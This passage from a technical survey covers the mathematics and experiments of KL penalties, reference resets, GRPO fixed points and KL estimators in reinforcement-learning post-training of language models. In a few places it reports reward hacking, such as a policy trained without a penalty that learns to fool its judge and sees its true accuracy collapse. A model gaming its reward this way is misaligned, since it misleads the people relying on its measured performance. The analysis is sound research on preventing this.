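For α = 0.3, three stages with momentum are equivalent to 3.69 ordinary ones. In a long run, each stage counts as 1/(1−α), or 1.43, ordinary stages. If the preference data are unlimited, this lowers the bound on the reward shortfall after T stages from the order of β/T to the order of (1−α)β/T. The improvement is a constant factor, whereas Nesterov's original momentum method improves the rate from 1/T to 1/T² on smooth convex problems. Momentum also increases the part of the bound that comes from limited data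 by a factor of 1/(1−α).

With endless stages, α only sets the pace. But in a run of three stages, α = 0.3 has the same effect on the exact endpoint as dividing β by 1.23. Comparing runs at the same β and the same number of stages therefore can't separate the effect of faster convergence from that of a weaker penalty.

He, Yuan and Gu made this comparison with the open-weight model Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a separate model to rank its responses. They measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The accelerated method scored 29.56% after two stages and 31.73% after three, compared with 26.92% and 29.95% for iterative DPO. The tilts predict this order, but when the team tried six values of α in the first extrapolation, the win rates ranged from 24.40% to 28.23% with no clear pattern. The 1.78-point lead after three stages could be similar noise.

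### How policy gradient can lose the best response

If every stage reached its optimum, a smaller β could achieve anything that resetting the reference does. Any advantage of resets must therefore come from how gradient training gets to the optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports such an advantage by proving that a fixed reference can leave training stuck for an exponentially long time.

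Their analysis uses a measure of how easily a model finds the best responses. Let Y*(x) be the set of responses to prompt x with the highest reward. The *response coverage* of the base model is

C = E_x[ 1 / π_0(Y*(x) | x) ]

For a single prompt, the fraction is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response. C is the average of this number over prompts, so lower values are better. With roughly C/ε samples per prompt, best-of-n sampling returns an optimal response except with a small probability ε.

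Training from such a model can still be slow. Huang and colleagues prove that for every ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt and C at most 6 on which basic policy gradient needs exponentially many steps to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there. The number of steps grows at least as fast as exp(c/√ε), for some constant c. The result holds for every learning rate up to 0.2 and every penalty weight, including zero. It assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts causes the delay.

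The expected reward rises throughout the run, but the probability of the optimal response first falls to an exponentially small value. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. It happens because the gradient, π(y)(r(y) − E[r]), includes the factor π(y), so training updates common responses faster than rare ones.

The best response can lose probability. Suppose the optimal response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, and a good response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2. The remaining 1/3 is spread over very many bad responses with a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.617. The gradient is 0.064 for the optimal response's logit and 0.142 for the good one's, while each bad response is too rare for its logit to change much. After normalization, one small step raises the log-probability of the good response by 0.060 times the learning rate and lowers that of the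 optimal response by 0.018 times the learning rate. An exact mirror-descent step always raises the probability of the optimal response.

As the optimal response becomes rarer, its contribution to the gradient shrinks. The total gradient can then be close to zero while the policy is still far from optimal, and the reward plateaus for a long time.

The KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent this. The policy can come within ε of the maximum reward only if β is of order ε. The penalty also barely changes when the policy stops giving a response. In the gradient, the pull back towards that response is β log(π_0(y)/π(y)), again multiplied by π(y). When β is small, this pull becomes strong only after the response's probability has fallen exponentially.

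With a positive β, the run would still reach the tilted distribution eventually. But a team could easily mistake a plateau in the reward curve for convergence and attribute the result to β when slow optimization caused it.

### What resets guarantee

To avoid the collapse, Huang and colleagues reset the reference to the latest policy at the start of every stage and keep the penalty strong (they write its weight, β, as 1/η). The strong penalty keeps each stage's target close to its starting point, where the optimization is well behaved, and the resets let the small improvements accumulate.

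Suppose each stage ends close enough to its target, in the sense that

KL(π_{t+1} || target) ≤ 1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

where T is the number of stages. Their theorem then says that the final policy's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most

log(2C) / (ηT)

The bound for exact updates is nearly the same, with log C in place of log(2C). The theorem also shows that, for most prompts, every policy produced during training is at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response.

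The bound depends on C only through its logarithm, so a base model that produces optimal responses a hundred times less often needs only somewhat more stages. The accuracy condition is much harder to meet. For C = 6, η = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the theorem requires 25 stages, each solved to within about a millionth of a nat. With 25 stages, "most prompts" means at least 76% of them. Real runs are far less accurate than this. Huang and colleagues note that one to four gradient steps per batch is common, whereas their theory suggests solving each stage more thoroughly.

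Huang and colleagues also bound the total number of gradient steps for a simplified PPO with resets and no clipping. On the problem where the fixed-reference method needs exponentially many steps, this method needs on the order of 1/ε³, ignoring logarithms. With every unknown constant set to one, the exponential bound is larger only when ε is below about 0.006, so evidence of an advantage at practical accuracies has to come from experiments. In their simulation, which uses exact gradients on a modified version of the hard problem, resets every 100 steps avoid the plateau.

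The bounds on the total number of steps apply only to *softmax-linear* policies, which choose responses using a fixed set of features, and only when the reward is a linear function of the same features. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. The theory also treats a whole response as one action, so it doesn't cover agents that take a sequence of actions. The collapse theorem proves that bad cases exist but doesn't establish how often real training resembles them.

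Shu and colleagues describe a separate problem with relying on a fixed reference. They study training on responses that the reference generated once, with each response weighted in proportion to exp(r/β). If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time and the target policy solves it 99% of the time, the weights are so uneven that it takes about 98 stored samples to match one sample from the target. By their formula, splitting the same change into four stages, each multiplying the odds of success by about ten, lowers that number to about three or less per stage. But this benefit comes from drawing new samples at each stage. PPO and GRPO already do that, so this argument isn't an extra reason to reset the reference when using them.

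### Testing the β/k equivalence

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than lower the effective penalty weight. Their task was summarizing Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They trained a proxy reward model on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by the gold judge. They then trained policies on the proxy with a variant of GRPO, either keeping the reference fixed or resetting it every 200 steps.

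In one comparison, Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.06 for the fixed-reference run and β = 0.3 for the run with resets. The two should match after five full stages, or 1,000 steps. They were compared at 1,200 steps, after six stages, when the equivalent weight for the run with resets was 0.05, close to the fixed run's 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar, as the equivalence predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

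No fixed β in the search matched the run with resets on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the search covered values from 0.03 to 0.08. Seven stages at β = 0.3 correspond to a fixed β of 0.043, which is within that range.

They also kept the original reference and lowered the penalty in steps, using β/i during stage i. If each stage converges, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference at every stage. It did clearly better than a constant β but worse than resetting. So, unlike in Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence alone did not determine the gold reward.

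The table gives the share of summaries that the gold judge preferred to the dataset's reference summaries. The last column shows results for *Trust Region DPO*, which is DPO with reference resets.

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | DPO | Trust Region DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
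| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

For GRPO, resets brought large gains on three of the four models and none on the fourth. For DPO, they made almost no difference. The DPO result is expected if resets only divide β by k and both methods use a well-chosen β, but the GRPO gains need another explanation.

Coverage collapse is one possible explanation. Under Huang and colleagues' theory, the penalty should be much stronger with resets than without. Consistent with this, Ackermann and colleagues searched values of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. But coverage collapse would lower the proxy reward, and the proxy rewards were similar.

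Another possible explanation is the KL estimate, which the team put directly into the loss. Differentiating the usual GRPO formula for this estimate does not give the gradient of KL(π || π_ref), and the discrepancy grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Resetting the reference keeps the discrepancy small, but the runs with a fixed reference may have been moving toward a different endpoint from the one in the derivation.

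The benefit was also less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives each method's win rate against reference responses at its best penalty strength. *Gradient regularization* is the team's own alternative to the KL penalty.

| Qwen2.5 model | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
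|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The team repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model twice more, with new starting policies and reward models. Resets scored lower than the fixed reference in one repetition, 22.3% to 25.1%, and higher in the other, 42.4% to 38.5%. Overall, resets did better in two of the five comparisons. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped early. If the reset interval was again 200 steps, some runs included only one or two resets, so AlpacaFarm is a weaker test of repeated resets than the summarization task.

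### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flat regions, where small changes to the network's parameters hardly affect the proxy reward. They argue that stochastic gradient descent tends to drift towards these regions late in training, and that each stage gives it more time to do so while the strong penalty keeps the policy close to the current reference.

In theory, the proxy reward should be more accurate at flat maxima. A small gradient favours flat maxima in parameter space, where similar responses rarely have very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, any sharp jump in the proxy must be an error.

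The last step comes with a formula. Suppose two responses count as similar when they are at most a distance δ apart, and the true reward of similar responses differs by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but differ in proxy reward by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ. The proxy's prediction loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

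2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 3, Lδ = 1 and P = 0.1, for example, the excess is at least 0.01. This proves that sharp jumps imply errors, but the converse can fail, because a proxy can be smooth and wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards flat regions could then even cause reward hacking.

The proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but language models generate discrete tokens. It requires a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. In mathematics, for instance, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

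Some of the experimental support comes from a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumped and then fell, and the sharpness of the reward and the proxy's prediction loss fell with it. Much of the decrease came after the reward had stopped rising, so a team that resets as soon as the reward levels off would miss that part. When the researchers compared reset intervals over 1,500 steps, longer stages gave more gold reward at a given KL divergence. This fits both the flatness explanation and Huang and colleagues' advice to solve each stage thoroughly.

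To test the idea more directly, Ackermann and colleagues penalized the size of the gradient and dropped the KL penalty. Their method maximizes

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. To approximate the extra term, the program computes the gradient, moves a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same samples. This makes each policy update about two and a half times slower. But in one set-up an update took 0.15 seconds and generating the responses took 7.4, so the total cost hardly changed.

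The gradient regularization penalty has zero gradient at every policy where the gradient of J is zero. These policies therefore remain fixed points, and the penalty can only affect which of them a run reaches. A KL penalty instead moves the fixed points themselves.

The method beat the fixed KL penalty in all five AlpacaFarm comparisons. It also helped when a small language model judged answers to grade-school math problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without any penalty learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The KL penalty raised accuracy to 55.5% and gradient regularization raised it to 67.8%.

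These results support penalizing large gradients, but they don't show that resets work for the same reason. In the three AlpacaFarm pipelines with the 1.5B model, resets beat the fixed reference only with the strongest reward model. If resets helped mainly by avoiding the reward model's errors, they should help most when it is weak.

### Reset rules in published recipes

Teams that reset the reference do so at very different intervals.

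| Method | When the reference changes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | When validation scores fall or stop rising | Optimizer state, and often data or settings |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Every 400 steps | – |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | At every policy iteration | – |
| Trust Region DPO | After a fixed number of updates | – |

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following in eight consecutive runs. Towards the end of the first run, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. The team reset the reference and the optimizer's state and continued with the same settings, and the validation scores began to rise again. ProRL, a related Nvidia project with a similar procedure, resets the reference when the reward stagnates,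 according to Ackermann and colleagues.

This was the cleanest of their resets, because most later ones came with other changes, such as more samples per problem or a penalty for unfinished responses. But it still reset both the reference and the optimizer. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and clearing them after a period of instability could help by itself. Isolating the effect of the reference would require resetting the two separately, and *Scaling Up RL* reports no such comparison.

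The team's explanation is that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and slowed learning. The size of the term in the loss is weak evidence for this, since GRPO subtracts the average reward, which keeps the reward part of the loss near zero even when its gradient is large. The penalty weight β was also only 0.0001. For a reward of 0 or 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10,000), so dividing β by eight would hardly change the endpoint. The penalty could still have slowed the run if the policy had drifted much further from the reference than its reward required.

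The same calculation applies to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *DeepSeek-R1*, which has a penalty weight of 0.001. With a reset every 400 steps, a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would have 26 stages. But the factor of exp(1,000) already makes a correct answer practically certain at the first stage's optimum, provided the reference can produce one at all. With penalties this weak and rewards that a program checks, resets can affect stability and speed, but the β/k rule barely changes the optimum.

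The Kimi models use a different kind of loss, which fits the log-ratio (new policy over previous policy) to the reward minus the prompt's average reward. Huang and colleagues classify this as a method with resets, because the previous policy in the ratio changes at every iteration. The loss implicitly keeps each policy near the previous one, without a separate penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version converges without losing coverage, again for softmax-linear policies.

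The Trust Region DPO paper gives another reason for resetting the reference. Ordinary DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, and the paper argues that moving the reference prevents this. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this explanation can't apply to GRPO, which learns from the policy's own samples and doesn't have this problem.

A team can also move the reference gradually, by averaging log-probabilities so that each reset moves it only a fraction a of the way to the current policy. After k fully solved stages, the tilt is (1 + a(k−1)) r/β. With a = 0.1, it takes 11 stages to reach the same tilt as two ordinary ones. The tilt still grows without limit as stages are added, so this averaging slows the run but doesn't change its endpoint.

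The result is different if every new reference keeps some of the original model. If each one is a geometric mixture with a share λ of π_0 and 1 − λ of the current policy, the tilt levels off at r/(λβ), so the run ends at the tilted distribution for a weight of λβ, however many resets follow. *Elastic Reset*, a 2023 method, is similar but moves the policy instead of the reference. Ackermann and colleagues describe it as keeping a running average of the network's parameters, starting from the initial model. At regular intervals the average replaces the policy, and a new average starts from the initial model again. Each replacement pulls the policy part of the way back toward the initial model, so that model and the averaging rate can still affect where a long run ends.

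## Reward scaling and KL estimators: settings that change the objective

Whenever the reference constrains the policy, the penalty weight β helps determine where training ends. But its effect depends on the scale of the reward and on the formula the code uses for the KL divergence. Teams often treat both as implementation details, although either can change the fixed point.

### The units of the reward

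The tilted distribution depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β. Multiplying every reward by c therefore has the same effect on the endpoint as dividing β by c, while adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Scoring right and wrong answers as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles the difference between them, which is equivalent to halving β. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can lead to different endpoints at the same β, and a β copied from another recipe may have a quite different effect with a new reward.

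The group mean that GRPO subtracts from each reward includes the reward of the response being scored. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this multiplies differences in reward by 1 − 1/G for groups of G responses. The effect is negligible for G = 64, but it halves the differences for G = 2. Leaving the scored response out of the mean avoids the problem.

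GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, σ, is equivalent to multiplying β by σ, so Vojnovic and Yun treat βσ as the effective regularization constant. The units of the reward cancel because σ scales with them. But σ differs between prompts and changes as the policy learns, so the effective penalty weight does too.

For right-or-wrong rewards, σ = √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. σ is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least halves the penalty's effective weight. The weight is β/2 at p = 0.5 and about β/10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong.

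### The fixed point of GRPO

Suppose the groups are very large, there is no clipping, and each round maximizes the objective exactly before the program recomputes the mean and standard deviation. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) prove in *f-GRPO & Beyond* that each round then produces the reference policy tilted by the standardized reward:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − m_t) / (βσ_t) )

Here m_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the last policy. With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct response gains the same factor over every wrong one, so it is enough to follow p. Writing logit(p) for log(p/(1−p)), the update is

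logit(p_{t+1}) = logit(p_ref) + 1 / (β √(p_t(1−p_t)))

A fixed point has the same p on both sides:

logit(p) = logit(p_ref) + 1 / (β √(p(1−p)))

Without the division, the last term would be 1/β and the equation would have exactly one solution, which is about 0.40 for p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1.

With the division, a run that starts at the reference overshoots to 0.75 in the first round and then settles at about 0.68. The equation also has an unstable second solution near 0.935. If p starts slightly below that value, it falls to about 0.68, but if it starts slightly above, it rises towards 1, because σ shrinks as the policy becomes more certain and this weakens the penalty further. The starting policy can therefore decide the endpoint even though the reference is frozen and β is positive. This would matter, for example, if a team resumed training from a strong checkpoint but kept an older, weaker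 model as the reference.

A small change in the reference can have the same effect. With β = 1, the two solutions exist only if p_ref is below about 0.256. A prompt that the reference solves 25% of the time ends at an 81% success rate, while one it solves 26% of the time ends at 100%. Without the division, the two prompts would end at 48% and 49%.

Mroueh (2025) derives this recursion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, with a small constant ε added to the variance so that the division is always defined. Mroueh proves that every fixed point has a higher success probability than the reference, and finds that there can be several, with p = 1 almost always among them. A fixed point attracts nearby runs if

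β > |2p − 1| p(1−p) / (2 [p(1−p) + ε]^(3/2))

With ε close to zero and β = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.39 at the lower solution and 1.76 at the upper one, so only the lower one is stable. A strong penalty doesn't always help the run converge. For β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001, Mroueh's recursion does not converge, and iterating it gives values of p that alternate between about 0.2% and 6%. This happens because each round is solved fully. With small enough steps, the same fixed point, at about 0.9%, would be stable, so here the step size decides whether the run converges.

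### Group size as an endpoint setting

Real groups are finite, which changes the equation. If a fraction m of a group is correct, the group's standard deviation is s = √(m(1−m)), and the advantages of its correct answers add up to Gs. Those of its wrong answers add up to −Gs. Dividing by the expected numbers of correct and wrong answers shows that the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

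E[s] / (p(1−p))

This replaces 1/√(p(1−p)) in the fixed-point equation. The new expression can never exceed √(G−1), so p = 1 is no longer a fixed point. The table gives the solutions for p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1.

| Group size | Endpoint from the reference | Unstable solution | Second stable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | none | none |
| 16 | 0.65 | none | none |
| 64 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
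| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.935 | 1 |

When the code divides by the standard deviation, group size affects the endpoint as well as the sampling noise. In groups of two, the advantage is 1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, whatever the gap between their rewards. Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO then optimizes pairwise preferences, as Nash learning from human feedback does. With an exact KL penalty, its fixed point is the penalized equilibrium for a weight of β/2. In the three-response example with β = 1, this equilibrium is about (0.28, 0.30, 0.41), and it would stay the same if the best response had a reward of 200 instead of 2.

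### What the GSM8K experiment tests

To check the theory, Mroueh trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for one epoch with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. Average test accuracy rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates hardly changed on problems that the reference model never solved, as the theory predicts. The average distance between each problem's success rate and its predicted fixed point fell and then levelled off. Mroueh attributes the remaining distance to statistical and computational errors.

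The experiment is a weak test of the formula, though, because β was so small. For β = 0.1, the large-group equation has a solution below 1 only if the reference succeeds less than about twice in a billion attempts. The predicted endpoint for any problem that the reference can realistically solve is therefore close to 100%, so any rise in accuracy, whatever its cause, would shrink the distance to it. The run's final accuracy was also far below these endpoints. A better test would use a β near 1, where the predicted endpoints are spread out, and compare runs with and without the division.

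Removing the division, as GARDO does for image models, gives every prompt the same β again. Without a reference penalty, there is no β to rescale, so the division mainly changes how quickly different prompts improve. Khatri and colleagues, whose baseline had no such penalty, likewise found that reward normalization mostly affects speed.

### Three KL estimators and two places to put them

The code also has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Let w(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y). The three common estimates for a response y drawn from π are

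k1 = −log w

k2 = (log w)² / 2

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of w over the policy's responses is 1, so k1 and k3 average to KL(π || π_ref), while k2 only approximates it. If π is a fair coin and π_ref lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. k1 is −0.59 for heads and 1.61 for tails, which average to 0.51. k3 is 0.21 for heads and 0.81 for tails, with the same average but less spread. k2 averages 0.73. Lower variance is a common reason for preferring k3, which GRPO uses.

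An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give an inaccurate gradient. The policy's parameters affect the divergence in two ways, by changing the log-ratio at each response and by changing how often each response appears. When code subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number, so the gradient includes only the second effect. When code adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient includes only the first.

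Tang and Munos (2025) work out the consequences in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The derivation uses the fact that ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because the probabilities always sum to one. The correct gradient is therefore

∇KL(π || π_ref) = E[ log(π/π_ref) ∇log π ]

Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly this. Putting k1 in the loss gives ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but no pull towards the reference. Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which is correct even though k2 itself is a biased estimate. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − w) ∇log π, and its average is

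−Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref || π)

This is the gradient of the divergence with its arguments reversed. The pull towards the reference comes entirely from the term w − 1, which is included only to reduce variance.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct |
| k1 in the loss | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | Correct |
| k3 in the loss | Gradient of the reversed divergence |
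| k3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus that of the reversed divergence |

The combination in the last row is dangerous. When a response has become rarer than it was under the reference, k1 is negative, so subtracting it from the reward gives the response a bonus that helps make it more common again. But k3 is never negative, so subtracting it penalizes the response and makes it rarer still. The corresponding objective rewards the policy for increasing KL(π_ref || π), which has no upper limit, so the objective has no optimum.

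Using k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss accounts for both effects and gives the correct gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

### The endpoint with k3 in the loss

A run with k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, maximizes E[r] − β KL(π_ref || π) when a response counts as a single action. Setting the derivative for each response equal to a shared constant λ gives r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, and therefore

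π(y) = βπ_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example with β = 1, λ is about 2.35 and the endpoint is about (0.21, 0.22, 0.57). The tilted distribution is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Tang and Munos ran small experiments with policies stored as tables and confirmed that training with k3 in the loss converges to this other policy. Larger samples brought the runs with the correct gradient closer to the tilted distribution, while the runs with k3 stayed at a distance from it.

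The two endpoints are close for β = 1 but not for smaller values. With β = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives the worst response a probability of about five in a billion, while the k3 endpoint gives it 2.5%. At the k3 endpoint, this probability falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially, so the policy keeps more of the reference's variety.

With k3 in the loss, the penalty is much weaker against responses that the reference almost never gives. In a note on KL losses, Kezhao Liu points out that any estimate in the loss is equivalent to some coefficient in the reward. For k3 that coefficient is 1 − w, so the penalty on a response can never exceed β, however far its probability rises above the reference's. With the correct gradient the coefficient is log(π/π_ref), which keeps growing. In the earlier example, a fourth response with a reference probability of one in a million, a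 proxy reward of 30 and no real value ended up with a probability of about 2% at β = 3. With k3 in the loss, it ends up with about 90%. A real run would first have to sample this response, but a team that relies on the penalty to prevent reward hacking should not assume that both versions offer the same protection.

The reversed divergence also removes the second solution of GRPO's fixed-point equation. Vojnovic and Yun show that with k3 in the loss, large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, the fixed point satisfies

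β(p − p_ref) = √(p(1−p))

For p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the only solution with k3 is about 0.67. The unstable solution near 0.935 therefore occurs in GRPO with an exact KL(π || π_ref) penalty, but not in GRPO as most people have coded it. Without the division by σ, the endpoint with k3 is about 0.45. In this example, the division moves the endpoint far more than the choice of divergence does.

For language models these formulas are only approximate, because the code usually computes the estimate for each token and sums the results. Each token also affects which tokens come later, and so affects their divergence from the reference. When the estimate is in the loss, the gradient misses this effect, even with k2. With k3, each token's term is the gradient of a reversed divergence, but the preceding text comes from the policy instead of the reference. Tang and Munos note that the sum of these terms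 is not even a partial gradient of any known divergence between whole responses. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's update accounts for the penalties on later tokens.

### Experiments with estimators

The most systematic comparison is *A Comedy of Estimators*, in which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems. They tested the k1 and k3 estimators in both the reward and the loss, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used a leave-one-out baseline and sampled only from the current policy.

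The failures matched the derivation. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training should have behaved as if there were no penalty, and in some runs it did. But the extra noise made other runs unstable, including the Llama runs at every β except 0.1.

k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably. The table gives the average relative advantage of k1 in the reward for β = 0.05. The out-of-domain tests are college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

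| Model | Math tests | Out-of-domain tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient and recommend configurations that have one as the default. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1 with the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, using k1 in one version and k3 in the other. Both versions outperformed k3 in the loss alone, as did k1 in the reward alone. Because k3 did well once its gradient was correct, the choice of estimator alone can't explain its weaker results.

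But at equal β, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss also have different endpoints. Suppose the reward is right-or-wrong and the reference solves a problem half the time. At β = 0.3, the tilted distribution, which is the endpoint for k1 in the reward, solves it 97% of the time, and the k3 endpoint solves it 87% of the time. At β = 1, the figures are 73% and 71%. k3 in the loss therefore limits accuracy more at the same β. Both methods did better with lower β, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no KL penalty did best. Some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may therefore come from limiting accuracy less. Both methods did best at the smallest β tested, so a fair comparison would try smaller values until each method stops improving.

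The penalty had a different role when the samples came from older policies. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and delayed the samples by up to 20 updates. With β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty that small hardly moves the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward, so here it mainly set the pace of training.

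None of the four configurations has an exact gradient when the samples come from an earlier policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the correct weighting for each kind of KL penalty in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. GRPO omits this weighting from its penalty. For k3, multiplying the estimate by π/π_t before differentiating restores the intended divergence, as Vojnovic and Yun also show. The weighting matters even when the samples come from the current policy, because the ratio then equals 1 but its gradient isn't zero, and that gradient supplies the missing part of the penalty's gradient.

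### The mean reward in Kimi's update

An approximation can also change the objective of a single update without changing where training ends. The update used for the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, which keeps each policy near the last one, is an example. With τ written for 1/η, the exact update for a penalty on the last policy alone is

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = r(y)/τ − log Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over responses from the last policy. Kimi's loss fits the log-ratio on the left by least squares but replaces τ log Z with the mean reward. The target becomes Δ(y)/τ, where Δ is the reward minus its mean.

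The approximation is accurate when τ is large. Otherwise the mean reward is too small, and a policy that matched every target would have probabilities that add up to more than one. The fit therefore has to compromise. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* solves for the best fit exactly. Minimizing the squared error subject to the probabilities summing to one gives

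log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = Δ(y)/τ − (λ/τ²) · π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)

where λ is the number that makes the sum come out right. The last term grows with the ratio of new to old probability, so the fit holds back the largest increases most. The same policy maximizes

E[r] − τ KL(π || π_t) − (λ/2τ) χ²(π || π_t)

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ²(π || π_t), is the average of (π/π_t − 1)² over responses sampled from π_t. It penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In a post about the work, Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that Kimi's method is more than KL regularization with a moving anchor.

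The extra penalty mainly slows the early rounds. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and τ = 0.1. The exact update raises the success rate to over 99.9% in one round, and Kimi's raises it to about 75%. After a second round both are above 99.9%.

The chi-squared penalty changes the path of training but not its limit. Like the KL penalty on the last policy, it vanishes when the policy stops moving, so it doesn't change the fixed points. Responses with equal rewards have equal Δ, and the update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If every round is solved exactly, the run ends where the exact update would, at the starting policy restricted to the highest-reward responses. The penalty does change the result of a run that stops after a few rounds. If π_t were frozen, the penalty would remain at the endpoint and move it.

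The mean reward is useful in practice because, when the target is estimated from few samples, one lucky correct response causes a much smaller update than it does with an estimate of log Z. Suppose a model generates 16 responses to a hard problem, with τ = 0.05, and one of the wrong responses needs a target. If the other 15 are also wrong, both methods set the target to zero. If one of them is correct, estimating log Z from the samples gives a target of −17.3, which means making the wrong response about 30 million times less likely. Using the mean reward gives −1.3, which means making it about four times less likely.

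*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* tested the update on math problems with rewards of 1 and −1. Each round collected 16 responses to each of 512 problems and used them for 16 successive updates. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school math competition. The on-policy gradient draws new samples for every update, and GSPO is a variant of GRPO that reweights whole responses instead of individual tokens.

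| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80% | 32.24% |
| GSPO | 13.75% | 43.96% |
| On-policy gradient | 18.49% | – |
| Kimi's update, τ = 0.005 | 19.58% | – |
| Kimi's update, τ = 0.01 | 17.55% | 42.55% |
| Kimi's update, τ = 0.02 | 19.58% | – |
| Kimi's update, τ = 0.1 | – | 44.01% |

Kimi's update clearly beat GRPO on both models, but it only matched GSPO on the larger one. It also roughly matched the on-policy gradient while training about 4.6 times as fast, because generating responses in large batches is more efficient. The version that estimates log Z was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger τ.

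Changing τ fourfold on the smaller model and tenfold on the larger one moved accuracy by only one or two points, in no consistent direction, as expected if τ is a pace setting. But the evidence is weak because these values of τ are so small that, even with a frozen reference, the optimum would be close to perfect accuracy on any problem the model can already solve occasionally.

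## Clipping, learning rate and runs without a reference penalty

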